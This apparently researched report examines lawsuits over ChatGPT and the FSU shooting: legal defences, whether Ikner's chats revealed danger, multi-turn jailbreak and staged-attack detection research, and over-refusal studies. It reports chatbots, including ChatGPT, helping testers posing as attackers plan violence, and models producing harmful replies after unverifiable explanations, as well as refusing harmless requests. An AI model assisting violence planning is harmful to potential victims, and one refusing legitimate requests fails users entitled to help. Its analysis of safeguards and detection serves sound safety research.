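The ruling carries limited weight against OpenAI. Conway left the question open for later in the case, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. Her decision does not bind the court hearing the FSU cases, which is in a different federal district. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts her scepticism with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia state court in the same month as her ruling. The Georgia judge applied First Amendment limits on defamation claims to a false statement by ChatGPT, which suggests that its output can count as speech.

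OpenAI may also have a better case than Character Technologies did. Garcia complained about an emotional relationship between a child and a fictional character. Ikner was an adult, and the exchanges central to the FSU lawsuits are mostly information about the world. Users have an interest in receiving such information whoever or whatever produces it, and Bloomberg Government reports that critics of the lawsuits also make this argument. A court could accept it without deciding whether a language model can speak.

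One weak point in a First Amendment defense is that no person chose the words Ikner read. The First Amendment protects human expression, so OpenAI would have to connect ChatGPT's sentences to choices its staff made, perhaps through training and the Model Spec. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the First Amendment would still protect a platform's decisions if its owners left them to an AI. The court did not have to answer that question.

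The other weak point is that the First Amendment does not protect speech that deliberately helps another person commit a crime. The law professor John Banzhaf expects a free-speech defence in the FSU case to fail, and cites a lawsuit against the publishers of a book that a murderer had used, according to The College Fix's *Accusations grow over ChatGPT's possible role in Florida State U. shooting*. He almost certainly means *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court rejected the publisher's First Amendment defence and let the relatives of three murder victims sue over *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers.

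That precedent threatens OpenAI less than Banzhaf suggests. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its legal argument, that it intended the book to help criminals. OpenAI concedes no such intent, and ChatGPT is plainly not a tool made for murderers. The case shows that factual instructions can lose their protection, but the plaintiffs would still have to explain why information given without any known criminal purpose should lose it too.

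### Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, an online service cannot be treated as the publisher of information supplied by someone else. If a user posts a threat on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. The protection does not cover content the service helped create.

Joshi and Askins argue that this limit makes the law a poor fit for a chatbot. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that "Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". OpenAI could argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written online. That argument is more plausible when ChatGPT quotes a web page it has just found than when it writes a new answer about a particular gun or a hypothetical shooting. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 applies.

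There is no public sign that OpenAI has used a Section 230 defence in the FSU cases, and Law360's summaries of the company's arguments do not mention one. Using it would be embarrassing for Altman. When he was asked at a 2023 Senate hearing whether the law covered OpenAI's product, he answered, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework", according to Semafor.

The two defences are also difficult to combine, because a free-speech defence is stronger if ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own expression, while Section 230 helps only if they are somebody else's. Lawyers often make alternative arguments, and OpenAI could avoid some of the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, but a judge would notice the conflict.

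If Section 230 did apply, OpenAI could also try to use it against a Florida prosecution, because the law makes an exception for federal crimes but not for state ones.

Plaintiffs in other cases have avoided disputes over content by suing over design. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had become addicted to social media. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that her lawyers focused on features that kept her using the apps rather than on anyone's posts. Joshi and Askins also describe their complaint as one about design. They may find it harder to separate design from content, because an endless feed is a problem whatever it contains, while the defect they allege in ChatGPT is largely that it wrote the wrong things to Ikner.

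## Whether the danger could be read from the whole conversation

Joshi says that Ikner's chats, read together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was about to hurt people. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned, and Brown thinks his questions were "not obviously asked with murderous intent". The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because a reader could have had good reason to worry about Ikner without knowing that he would open fire at the student union just before noon. The certainty required also depends on the response. A slight suspicion is enough for a chatbot to ask a user what is wrong, but a company should have much better evidence before it calls the police.

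### The messages, sorted by how telling they are

| How telling | Subjects | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Homework, clothes, haircuts, exercise, dating, religion, video games | Almost nothing about a plan |
| Harmless alone but telling together | How two guns work, when the student union is busy, what happens to school shooters, past attacks, how many victims bring media coverage | Little one at a time, a great deal on the same morning |
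| About a shooting at FSU | The 2014 shooting there, how the country would react to another, whether a particular number of victims would be enough | A possible target and perhaps a motive |

Most of the 13,000 messages are harmless, though some look sinister in hindsight. WKMG ClickOrlando found that Ikner asked about terrorist plotlines in a *Call of Duty* game and wanted ChatGPT to compare him with the hero of *Dead Space*, a horror game. Joshi's complaint treats his interest in shooting games as significant, but millions of people play them, so it is almost no help in identifying an attacker.

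Ikner's suicidal messages don't fit the table. They were alarming on their own from March 2024 onwards, but they mainly suggested that he was a danger to himself. In an April article on chatbots and violence, Mother Jones (2026) calls suicidality a core factor in many mass shootings, but hardly any suicidal people become mass shooters. The messages were therefore only weak evidence that he would hurt anyone else, though they were a strong reason to offer him help.

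Some of his questions are stronger evidence of danger together than separately because few harmless people have a reason to ask all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that three questions are each ten times as common among people planning an attack as among everyone else: how a gun's safety works, when a building is busy, and how many victims make the news. If the questions were independent, the combination would be a thousand times as common among the planners. The real figure would be lower because the questions are not fully independent. A crime novelist, for example, might ask all three for the same innocent reason. Judging how likely it is that someone who asks all three is planning an attack also requires knowing how rare planners are among ChatGPT's users.

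The timing of the questions also matters, because Ikner used ChatGPT almost every day for more than a year. Over that long, a curious person could easily ask about guns, a famous massacre and the lunch queue, but asking about all three in one morning is much less likely to be a coincidence.

### Innocent readings of the questions about FSU

In March 2025 Ikner asked about the 2014 shooting at FSU. The question could easily have been innocent, since students are naturally curious about a notorious event on their own campus.

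On the morning of the attack, Ikner asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. He had just asked it what the point of life was. There had been a school shooting two days earlier, according to Orlando Weekly, and a student might have asked about the reaction for an essay. A frightened student would more naturally have asked how likely an attack was or what to do in one. On its own, the question about FSU gave more reason to worry about Ikner than to suspect him of planning an attack.

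It is harder to find an innocent reason for asking whether a particular number of victims at FSU would be enough. The best explanation is that the question was part of a conversation about the press. ChatGPT had suggested that the recent shooting got little coverage perhaps because nobody died. Someone with a theory about media bias could then have asked how many victims it takes and applied the answer to their own university. This reading is plausible as long as the conversation stays on the media.

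Within about two hours, however, Ikner also asked how to fire a shotgun and a Glock and when the student union was busiest. A charitable reader would need either a separate reason for each subject, perhaps a long-standing interest in guns and a wish to avoid the lunchtime crowd, or a single reason for everything, such as research for a story. But he mentions no story in the published messages, he had uploaded photographs of real guns, and he wrote about his despair in the first person. By 11:54 an innocent reading was still possible, but anyone who could see the whole morning's messages should have taken the danger seriously.

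Joshi's claim about a "thinking human" is therefore persuasive for the last morning but much less so for the year before it. Nobody seems to have tested it for either period. People who know about the attack will probably find the signs more obvious than they were, so a fair test would use readers who do not know the outcome. They would get Ikner's chats mixed with those of harmless users who had also asked about guns and past shootings, with the names removed, and try to pick out his.

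### Judging one message at a time

In message-level detection, a classifier scores one message at a time, sometimes with the chatbot's reply, against a written rule or patterns it has learned from examples. It keeps no information from earlier messages.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a rule of this type for finding users who intend to harm others. The rule covers making explicit threats, planning details, identifying a target and asking for methods. It excludes past intentions, metaphors, fiction and video games. The researchers wrote it to study chat logs, and OpenAI has not published the rules its own classifiers use.

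Under this rule, hardly any of Ikner's published messages would clearly count. When he asked whether McVeigh was right, he expressed no wish to hurt anyone. His questions about a shooting at FSU named a possible target but contained no threat. The shotgun question was a request for methods only if the reader already knew what he meant to do. A looser rule would catch more of these messages, but also messages from history students and people upset by the news.

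### Judging the conversation as a whole

For conversation-level detection, the program receives everything the user and the chatbot have written so far. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) sets this out formally for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce something it should refuse. If x₁ is the first message and xₜ the latest, the program receives

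C = (x₁, x₂, … , xₜ)

and estimates p(C), the probability that the conversation is harmful. It raises an alert as soon as p(C) reaches a threshold, τ.

There are several ways to estimate the risk. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, score the latest message and the history separately and then combine them:

risk = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

R is the risk of the latest message by itself, from 1 to 5. H is higher if the conversation so far seems to show harmful intent, or if the chatbot's last reply may have helped with something harmful. The expression in brackets sets how much H counts. It is 1 when the latest message looks harmless (R = 1), 0.5 when R = 3, and 0 when R = 5, because an openly dangerous message can be judged without context. The system answers normally if the total is low, gives a restricted answer if it is medium, and refuses if it is high.

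This formula suits Ikner's question about the student union because the question would score only 1 by itself, so the history would count in full. If the system had judged the earlier exchange about victims at FSU a sign of harmful intent, the total could have been high enough for a restricted answer or a refusal.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika et al., 2026) instead trains a model to write out its reasoning before each reply. The model first lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading and the best case for a hostile one, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. It uses these to rate the overall risk from 1 to 5 and decide whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. For the union question, the two readings would be a student planning lunch and a gunman choosing when to attack. The researchers included both readings because a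 model that considers only one tends to settle on it too early and then justify it.

All these methods can lose information when a user changes the subject. Ma and colleagues add a penalty when the risk keeps climbing from one message to the next, because attackers who work in stages usually start with something harmless and build towards what they want. On the last morning, Ikner's messages went roughly the other way, from a question about a shooting at his university to plain questions about guns and a building, so they seemed less alarming as he went on.

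A new chat is a bigger problem, because a program that reads only the current chat has no history for the first message. If the shotgun question at 11:54 opened a new chat, a conversation-level detector would have had only that question to assess, just as a message-level detector would.

The program could in principle read all of a user's chats, but processing thirteen months of Ikner's messages every time he typed something would be slow and take a lot of computing power. Keeping summaries would take less. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, a reviewer looking for suicide risk receives the whole current session along with background summaries and material from earlier sessions. The reviewer has instructions to use the older material as context and to judge only the current session.

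Summaries can also miss the danger, because whoever writes one must guess what will matter later. A summary of Ikner's chats from March 2025 might have recorded an interest in history and terrorism, which many students share. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over separate sessions, found that reducing a user's history to a single measure can hide the relevant signal among unrelated material, and Ikner's chats contained a lot of unrelated material.

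### What the detection experiments found

Three studies from 2026 measured both how well a system dealt with harm spread over several messages and how often it obstructed harmless users.

| Study | Material | Result | Cost to harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miah and colleagues | Seven kinds of staged attack on a small language model | Attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time, against 74.9% with no defence | The model complied with 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects |
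| Ma and colleagues | Two kinds of staged attack on two small models | Attacks succeeded 0.2% to 4.0% of the time, against 73% to 100% with no defence | The models refused 12.4% and 18.8% of harmless prompts, against 9.6% and 16.0% with no defence |
| Leng and colleagues | Hateful picture stories made of innocent-looking parts | A monitor that read all the prompts so far caught 97.3% | It wrongly flagged 1.82% of harmless stories |

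In over 70% of the attacks that Ma and colleagues tested, their system first refused at the second message or later. This is fairly direct evidence against judging messages in isolation, at least for conversations designed to escalate. Most of the false alarms came from the part of the system that scores single messages, which reacted to words such as "kill" in a programmer's question about killing a computer process. Adding the conversation history seems to have caused fewer false alarms than one might expect, but the harmless prompts in that test were single questions, so the result does not show how often the system would interrupt a long, harmless conversation.

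In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied a different harm with a similar structure. They wrote sequences of two to five picture requests, each ordinary by itself, that together told a hateful story. For comparison, they made a harmless version of each story by editing it just enough to remove the hateful meaning. Dedicated image-safety models found at most 34.9% of the hateful sets, and a strong general-purpose model found 67.5%. Another monitor found 97.3%, but it read the written requests instead of the finished pictures, so part of its advantage may come from easier material. Its false-alarm rate corresponds to about six of the 330 harmless versions.

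These results are good evidence that software can recognise a harmful purpose that no single message reveals. It is less clear how far they apply to Ikner. In the staged attacks, a program plays the user and works towards a request that the model should refuse, so the researchers know which conversations are harmful. Ikner's conversation that morning did not end in such a request. ChatGPT may tell almost anyone how a safety mechanism works or when a building is busy, so a detector would have had to judge why he wanted the information.

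He also disguised nothing. He named his university and the subject openly, so a detector would not have had to detect a false story. But Miah and colleagues trained their model partly on signs of manipulation, and his published messages contain hardly any, which could make the danger harder for that model to detect.

*Magnet* recommends focusing less on a user's intent and more on what the user has gradually enabled the system to produce. That makes sense for malicious software, where harmless-looking pieces can add up to a rare capability. It fits Ikner's case less well. The facts he received were mostly easy to find elsewhere, and they were dangerous because of what he allegedly meant to do.

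Real traffic is also far more varied than a test set. About half the stories in Leng and colleagues' data were hateful, whereas almost all of ChatGPT's traffic is harmless.

In June 2025, two months after the FSU shooting, OpenAI's own scans flagged the account of the person later accused of the Tumbler Ridge attack, according to Mother Jones. That user had described scenarios involving gun violence at length. Ikner mentioned violence much more briefly, usually as a question, so a system that caught the other user could easily have missed him.

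### Tests by people posing as attackers

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested whether chatbots respond to warning signs. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys who gave signs of an interest in violence, and took ten popular chatbots through 18 scenarios, including school shootings and knife attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

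Eight of the ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, helped in more than half of their responses. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, the two highest rates. DeepSeek ended one exchange about choosing rifles by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses.

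Claude's result is the most relevant to the FSU case. If one widely used chatbot could usually connect a worrying remark with a later practical question, it is hard to argue that this was technically impossible in late 2025. OpenAI could fairly reply that the test included no harmless users. A chatbot that refused every question about guns would have done very well, and the published results do not show how Claude would respond to a teenager with a school project on mass shootings. The testers also gave clearer warning signs than Ikner did in most of his messages, and they ran the test eight months after the attack, when several of the chatbots were using newer models.

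Mark Follman's test for Mother Jones (2026) was smaller but closer to the FSU case. On 14 April 2026 he held two spoken conversations with ChatGPT, and in the second he copied Ikner's question about a gun's safety. He never said that he meant to kill anyone, though he came close. In the first conversation, ChatGPT became cautious after he said he would not be shooting at a range, and it remained so. In the second, it encouraged him and gave him advice on weapons and preparation for about 20 minutes, continuing even after he mentioned bystanders screaming and the police shooting back. It mostly stopped cooperating only near the end.

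Follman got caution from ChatGPT in one conversation and enthusiasm in the other on the same day, which shows that its responses were inconsistent, though two conversations are too few to establish how often it fails. His remarks in the second conversation were more explicit than anything in Ikner's published messages. This makes it less likely that the 2025 version missed the danger Ikner posed only because the signs in his messages were subtle. OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its scans had flagged his account.

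### What human threat assessors look for

Threat assessors are specialists, usually from policing or mental health, who judge whether a worrying person is moving towards violence. Many use a model called the path to intended violence. The path begins with a grievance and goes through violent ideas, research and planning, preparation, and tests of the target's security before the attack. People can skip stages, go back or stop. At any stage they may tell someone what they are thinking, which assessors call leakage.

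*Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) counted these signs among 175 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1999 and 2024. Several of the signs have counterparts in Ikner's chats.

| Sign | Share of the 175 attackers | Ikner's published messages |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 85.7% | Debatable: he asked about a shooting at FSU but stated no intention |
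| A threat of any kind | 64.6% | None |
| Research on the location | 25.7% | He asked when the student union was busiest |
| Study of other mass shooters | 25.1% | He asked about Virginia Tech, Columbine and others |
| Study of other violent offenders | 19.4% | He asked about McVeigh at least three times |
| Research on weapons | 17.1% | He asked how two guns worked |
| Fame-seeking | 16.6% | He asked how many victims bring media coverage |

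An assessor with the full logs would have found at least four research or planning behaviours in Ikner's messages. The 99 attackers known to have done any research or planning showed about three each on average. However, the two most common signs in the table are the ones his messages show least clearly. Schildkraut and colleagues stress that often no single sign is enough and that the risk becomes clearer when several appear together, which is a more careful version of the plaintiffs' argument.

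The percentages don't measure how well the signs predict an attack. They are the share of attackers who showed each sign, whereas prediction depends on the share of people showing a sign who go on to attack. Schildkraut and colleagues had no comparison group of people who never attacked anyone. They also included only cases with warning signs on record, which were 171 of the 370 mass shootings they identified. Even the figure for leakage would fall to around 40% if the other cases involved no leakage, though the records for some of them may be poor.

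Some assessors use a more formal checklist, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18). Its 18 indicators are divided between recent warning behaviours, such as fixation and leakage, and longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance. The checklist produces no automatic verdict, so the assessor has to weigh the indicators. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's coding of this checklist with that of two trained people. Researchers were therefore already testing GPT-4o, the model that probably answered Ikner, as an assistant for assessors two months before the attack. But they had given it the checklist and told it what to look for, whereas in an ordinary chat its task was to answer the user's question.

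Unlike a detector, a human assessor can also talk to relatives, teachers and colleagues, and find out whether the person has access to guns. As Mother Jones points out, chats give at most a partial picture of someone's behaviour and circumstances. But they can also contain things that only the company can see, whereas in Schildkraut and colleagues' cases, friends, parents and co-workers were most likely to notice leakage.

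Assessors also ask questions. Follman showed his results to an experienced assessor, who called them "very disturbing" and objected above all to the lack of any real questioning or pushback. The assessor said young attackers are often highly ambivalent, so it can help to ask what is wrong, show concern and urge them to tell someone. The April 2025 Model Spec ruled out such questions only when they were used to decide whether to refuse, so ChatGPT could still have asked a despairing student why he was thinking about a shooting at his university. ChatGPT would have needed much less certainty to ask that than to refuse, and asking would have done little harm if Ikner had turned out to be just a worried student.

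### OpenAI's changes for long and repeated conversations

On 28 April 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had made ChatGPT better at recognising warning signs in long conversations. It gave details on 14 May in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company had trained ChatGPT to take earlier parts of a chat into account when responding to a later request, and had introduced "safety summaries", which carry information from one chat to another.

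A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes these summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier messages that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then try to calm the user, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative. The notes are separate from the memory feature that personalises ChatGPT's answers, and for now they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

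OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult, made-up conversations where the risk emerged gradually.

| Improvement in safe responses | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% | 39% |

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rates and does not say whether it means percentages or percentage points. If ChatGPT had responded safely half the time before the change, an improvement of 16% could mean 58% or 66% afterwards, so it would still have failed in at least a third of the hard cases. If Ikner asked his questions about FSU, the guns and the union in a single chat, the smallest gain is the most relevant to his case.

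OpenAI also checked the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note that someone had talked about killing people could affect how ChatGPT treats them in later chats. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for everyday use, but it does not measure how ChatGPT now treats a harmless user who often asks about guns and massacres.

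OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. Follman's testing came a month before the announcement, and no outside group appears to have published a comparison of ChatGPT before and after the change.

A safety summary could have made a difference on 17 April 2025 if Ikner asked about the shotgun in a new chat. A summary saying that he had a history of suicidal messages, and had asked that morning about the number of victims at his own university, would have given ChatGPT the context that the shotgun question lacked. But the system would first have had to treat the earlier exchange as high-risk, and ChatGPT had answered it as a question about the news. The summary would also have had to be ready in less than two and a half hours, the time between the question about victims at FSU and the last one about the shotgun. OpenAI does not say how soon after a chat the system writes its summary.

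## How many harmless users a stricter system would catch

If OpenAI set its safeguards to react to weaker signs of danger, they would flag more people who are planning violence, but also more hunters, novelists and worried students. How many more depends mainly on how rare attackers are.

### Rare attackers and common false alarms

The base rate is the share of all users who are planning an attack. A false alarm is a harmless user whom the safeguard flags as dangerous. Precision is the share of flagged users who are dangerous.

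Suppose, purely for illustration, that ChatGPT has a billion users and that 100 of them are planning attacks, a base rate of one in ten million. A detector flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 90 planners and about a million harmless people:

precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.009%

The detector wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless users, yet only about one in 11,000 of the users it flags is dangerous. For half of the flagged users to be dangerous, it could wrongly flag only about 90 out of every billion harmless users.

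The figure of 100 planners is a guess. Schildkraut and colleagues identified 370 mass shootings in the United States over 26 years, or about 14 a year, so 100 is a reasonable order of magnitude for mass shootings worldwide. The number would be much higher if it included every planned assault or domestic killing. But even with 10,000 planners, the same detector would flag 9,000 of them along with a million harmless people, so fewer than 1% of the people it flagged would be planners.

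Suppose OpenAI made the detector stricter by lowering its threshold, and it then caught 95 of the 100 planners but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. OpenAI would find five more planners and flag nine million more harmless people.

The number of reviewers needed also depends heavily on whether the 0.1% is a yearly or a daily rate. If reviewers spend five minutes on each flagged user, a million false alarms a year would occupy about 40 full-time staff, which OpenAI could easily afford. The company told NPR that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day, according to Michigan Public. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of 300 million people each day, OpenAI would need about 3,000 reviewers.

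A million false alarms is a strong reason not to ban or report everyone the detector flags, but a much weaker reason not to scan, because later checks can clear most of the harmless users. In the next example, each later check still flags 90% of the remaining planners and clears 99% of the remaining harmless users.

| Stage (illustrative) | Planners left | Harmless users left | Share who are planners |
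|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Automated flag | 90 | About 1 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| A slower model reads the whole conversation | 81 | About 10,000 | 1 in 125 |
| A person reviews it | 73 | About 100 | 2 in 5 |

OpenAI's own process works roughly this way. The example is optimistic because it assumes that each check errs independently of the others. If the first program flags a novelist's research, the second may well flag it for the same reason. Each check also takes time and misses some people who are really planning violence.

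OpenAI seems to have had few reviewers to spare. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. In early 2025 the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A lower threshold would have achieved little that April without more people to read the flagged messages.

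### Adding up the evidence on one user

Instead of sorting users into flagged and unflagged, a system could keep a running estimate for each user and revise it after every message. The revision depends on the message's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the message is among planners than among everyone else. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the message = odds before it × likelihood ratio

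Suppose 5% of planners ask whether a certain number of victims at their own university would make the news, and 0.005% of other users do, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Among a billion users, 100 of them planners, five planners and about 50,000 harmless people would ask the question. The odds that any one of them is a planner would be about 1 to 10,000.

Two further questions raise the odds again. All the ratios here are invented.

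| Message | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Whether a number of victims at the user's university would make the news | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| How a gun's safety works | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| When a campus building is busy | 5 | 1 in 200 |

The user is now 50,000 times as likely as the average user to be planning an attack, but is still almost certainly harmless. The order of the messages doesn't change the final figure, but it affects how early the odds rise. Of these questions, Ikner started with the one that raises the odds most, more than two hours before the attack.

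Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the messages are independent within each group, so that a planner who asks one of the questions is no more likely than other planners to ask the next, and likewise for harmless users. But harmless people often ask related questions, as a crime novelist would, and once the first has revealed an interest in shootings, the later ones add less evidence. If the later questions' ratios fell from 10 and 5 to 2 and 1.5, the final odds would be about one in 3,300 instead of one in 200, and simple multiplication would have overstated them by a factor of more than 16.

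Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ratios, and OpenAI probably has only half the data it would need to calculate them. It could count how many users ask about victims at a named university and then about a gun on the same morning. If only 500 harmless people asked the question about victims, rather than 50,000, that question alone would raise the odds that a user was planning an attack to one in 100. But OpenAI would also need to know how often planners ask such questions. The known cases are too few to give a reliable figure, and they are skewed because they include only attackers whose chats the police or the company later examined.

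### Matching the response to the evidence

Whether odds of one in 200 are high enough depends on the response. A simple rule is to act if

odds > harm done to a harmless user ÷ harm prevented if the user is a planner

At odds of one in 10,000, a chatbot would ask 10,000 harmless people a concerned question for each planner it reached. If answering took ten seconds, that would take them about 28 hours altogether. Staff would need about 830 hours to review the same people. Either seems a small burden for a fair chance of stopping a mass shooting. Ten thousand bans would be much harder to defend, and 10,000 police visits would be absurd. At odds of one in 200, though, deciding whether to send police would be difficult.

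The rule also has to account for responses that don't prevent harm. Withholding the student union's busy hours would barely inconvenience a harmless student, but it would also have prevented little, because Ikner could have found them elsewhere.

OpenAI described most of these responses in April 2026. Its reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user information, and the company refers users to the police only when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The table also includes a question about the user's purpose and shows how each response would apply to Ikner's published messages. The times are judgements based on what he wrote, without using knowledge of the attack.

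| Response | Cost to a harmless user | When Ikner's messages justified it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis support | Almost none | From March 2024, and again on the evening of 16 April |
| A question about purpose | A few seconds and perhaps some offence | Before 9:27, when he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU |
| A limited answer | Less useful information | From about 9:28, when he asked about a number of victims at FSU |
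| Human review | A stranger reads private messages | From about 9:28, more urgently after the questions about guns and the union |
| A ban | Loss of the service and perhaps of past work | Only after a reviewer had read the morning's messages together |
| A call to the police | Questioning, a search or worse | Arguable late in the morning, after the same review |

Crisis support is the easiest intervention to justify because it does not require predicting violence. Ikner had been making suicidal admissions for more than a year, including one the night before the attack, according to Orlando Weekly. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify if the user seemed to need support. The feature might have alerted someone who knew Ikner, but only if he had set it up.

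If ChatGPT had asked about his purpose after the first FSU question, it would have treated him as a student who might be frightened or in despair. He could have lied, but he had been open with ChatGPT about much else, and even if he had lied, his later questions might have contradicted the innocent purpose he gave.

After the question about victims, ChatGPT had reason to answer later questions more carefully. When asked about the guns, it could have kept the safety warnings, left out the operating instructions and suggested seeing an instructor. Among honest gun owners, this would have affected only those who had just asked about deaths on a campus, and it would have inconvenienced them only slightly.

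The case for human review at 9:28 depends on how many other users send similar messages. If users send a few hundred a day worldwide, a small team could read them all within the hour. If they send tens of thousands, a reviewer might not have reached Ikner's before 11:57. He asked the practical questions over the two hours after 9:28, so a reviewer who opened the conversation at 10:00 might have seen much less than one who opened it at 11:30.

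A ban is an odd response to someone who may be both suicidal and violent. It stops ChatGPT from answering him, but it also ends the conversation in which he was revealing his state of mind, and it might add to his grievance. OpenAI could probably have banned Ikner much earlier over the reported sexual descriptions of a minor, without having to predict a shooting.

OpenAI has since adopted a version of the limited answer. ChatGPT is to respond more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, though the company has not defined those signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A broad definition could catch many of the harmless users described above, but they would get a vaguer answer, which is easier for them to fix than a ban.

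### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. Developers have reduced it a good deal, at least on the standard tests. Those tests are "close to saturated" for six current models, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), so they leave little room for further improvement.

Results from tests on violence and weapons are less consistent. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military law and rules of engagement, Qwen 3 Next refused 1.7% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 1.1%. The refusals tended to be on the gravest subjects, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they should treat detainees. But *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on questions written by US Army veterans and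 found that models refused many legitimate questions about violence, terrorism and military technology. The results probably differ because questions about the law of war sound more innocent than questions about weapons, which are closer to what a hunter would ask.

Counting refusals also misses answers that are polite but useless. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the needed information each model gave harmless users. They took 398 requests that looked harmful and gave each one an innocent purpose and a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve it. One user who asks about impersonating a celebrity on social media, for example, turns out to be taking a marketing course. A program then played the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 models.

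The models' first replies covered only 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist. When the user stated the innocent purpose at the start, coverage rose to between 25.1% and 72.1%, so the models had often been able to provide more than they did. When the user explained the purpose over several messages, coverage reached 37.0% to 75.2%.

Some of the shortfall in the initial figures comes from ordinary misunderstanding, so these figures are not refusal rates. For example, a model that reads a request about impersonation literally cannot guess that the user wants to know about brand voices.

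After an unhelpful reply, explaining the purpose of the request raised a reply's coverage by 16.4 percentage points compared with the model's average, while complaining about the refusal lowered it by 7.1 points. This is a problem for honest users, who are quite likely to complain when wrongly refused.

Explanations also led to more harmful replies. The researchers scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5 and counted the conversations with at least one reply that scored 4 or more.

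| Model | Checklist covered: first reply | After explanation | Conversations with a harmful reply: first reply | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6% | 74.8% | 7.8% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Some of this increase comes from the method. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce one bad reply, and GPT-5.4's average harm score also rose when users explained nothing, though by about half as much. But the explanations clearly contributed too. The simulated users were honest only because the researchers designed them to be. The models could not check their explanations, and someone planning an attack could type the same sentences.

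Claude Haiku 4.5's coverage more than doubled while its share of conversations with a harmful reply rose by only 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that greater coverage need not bring a large increase in harmful replies. A model can apparently learn to treat an explanation as a reason to help with the stated purpose, but not as permission to answer everything. Zheng and colleagues also found that conversations ended at similar levels of harm whether the model initially refused outright or helped. An outright refusal therefore gave little lasting protection against a user who kept going.

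These studies tested separate requests or fairly short conversations. None measured how a stricter system would affect an ordinary gun owner who has used ChatGPT daily for a year and follows news about shootings, the kind of user it would be most likely to mistake for Ikner.

### What harmless users would lose

About a third of American adults own a gun. A hunter or new owner who asks how a safety mechanism works needs an accurate answer, because a vague one could lead to an accident. A system that reacted to gun questions alone would fail millions of such people for almost no gain, while one that reacted only when gun questions followed a question about deaths at a school would affect very few of them.

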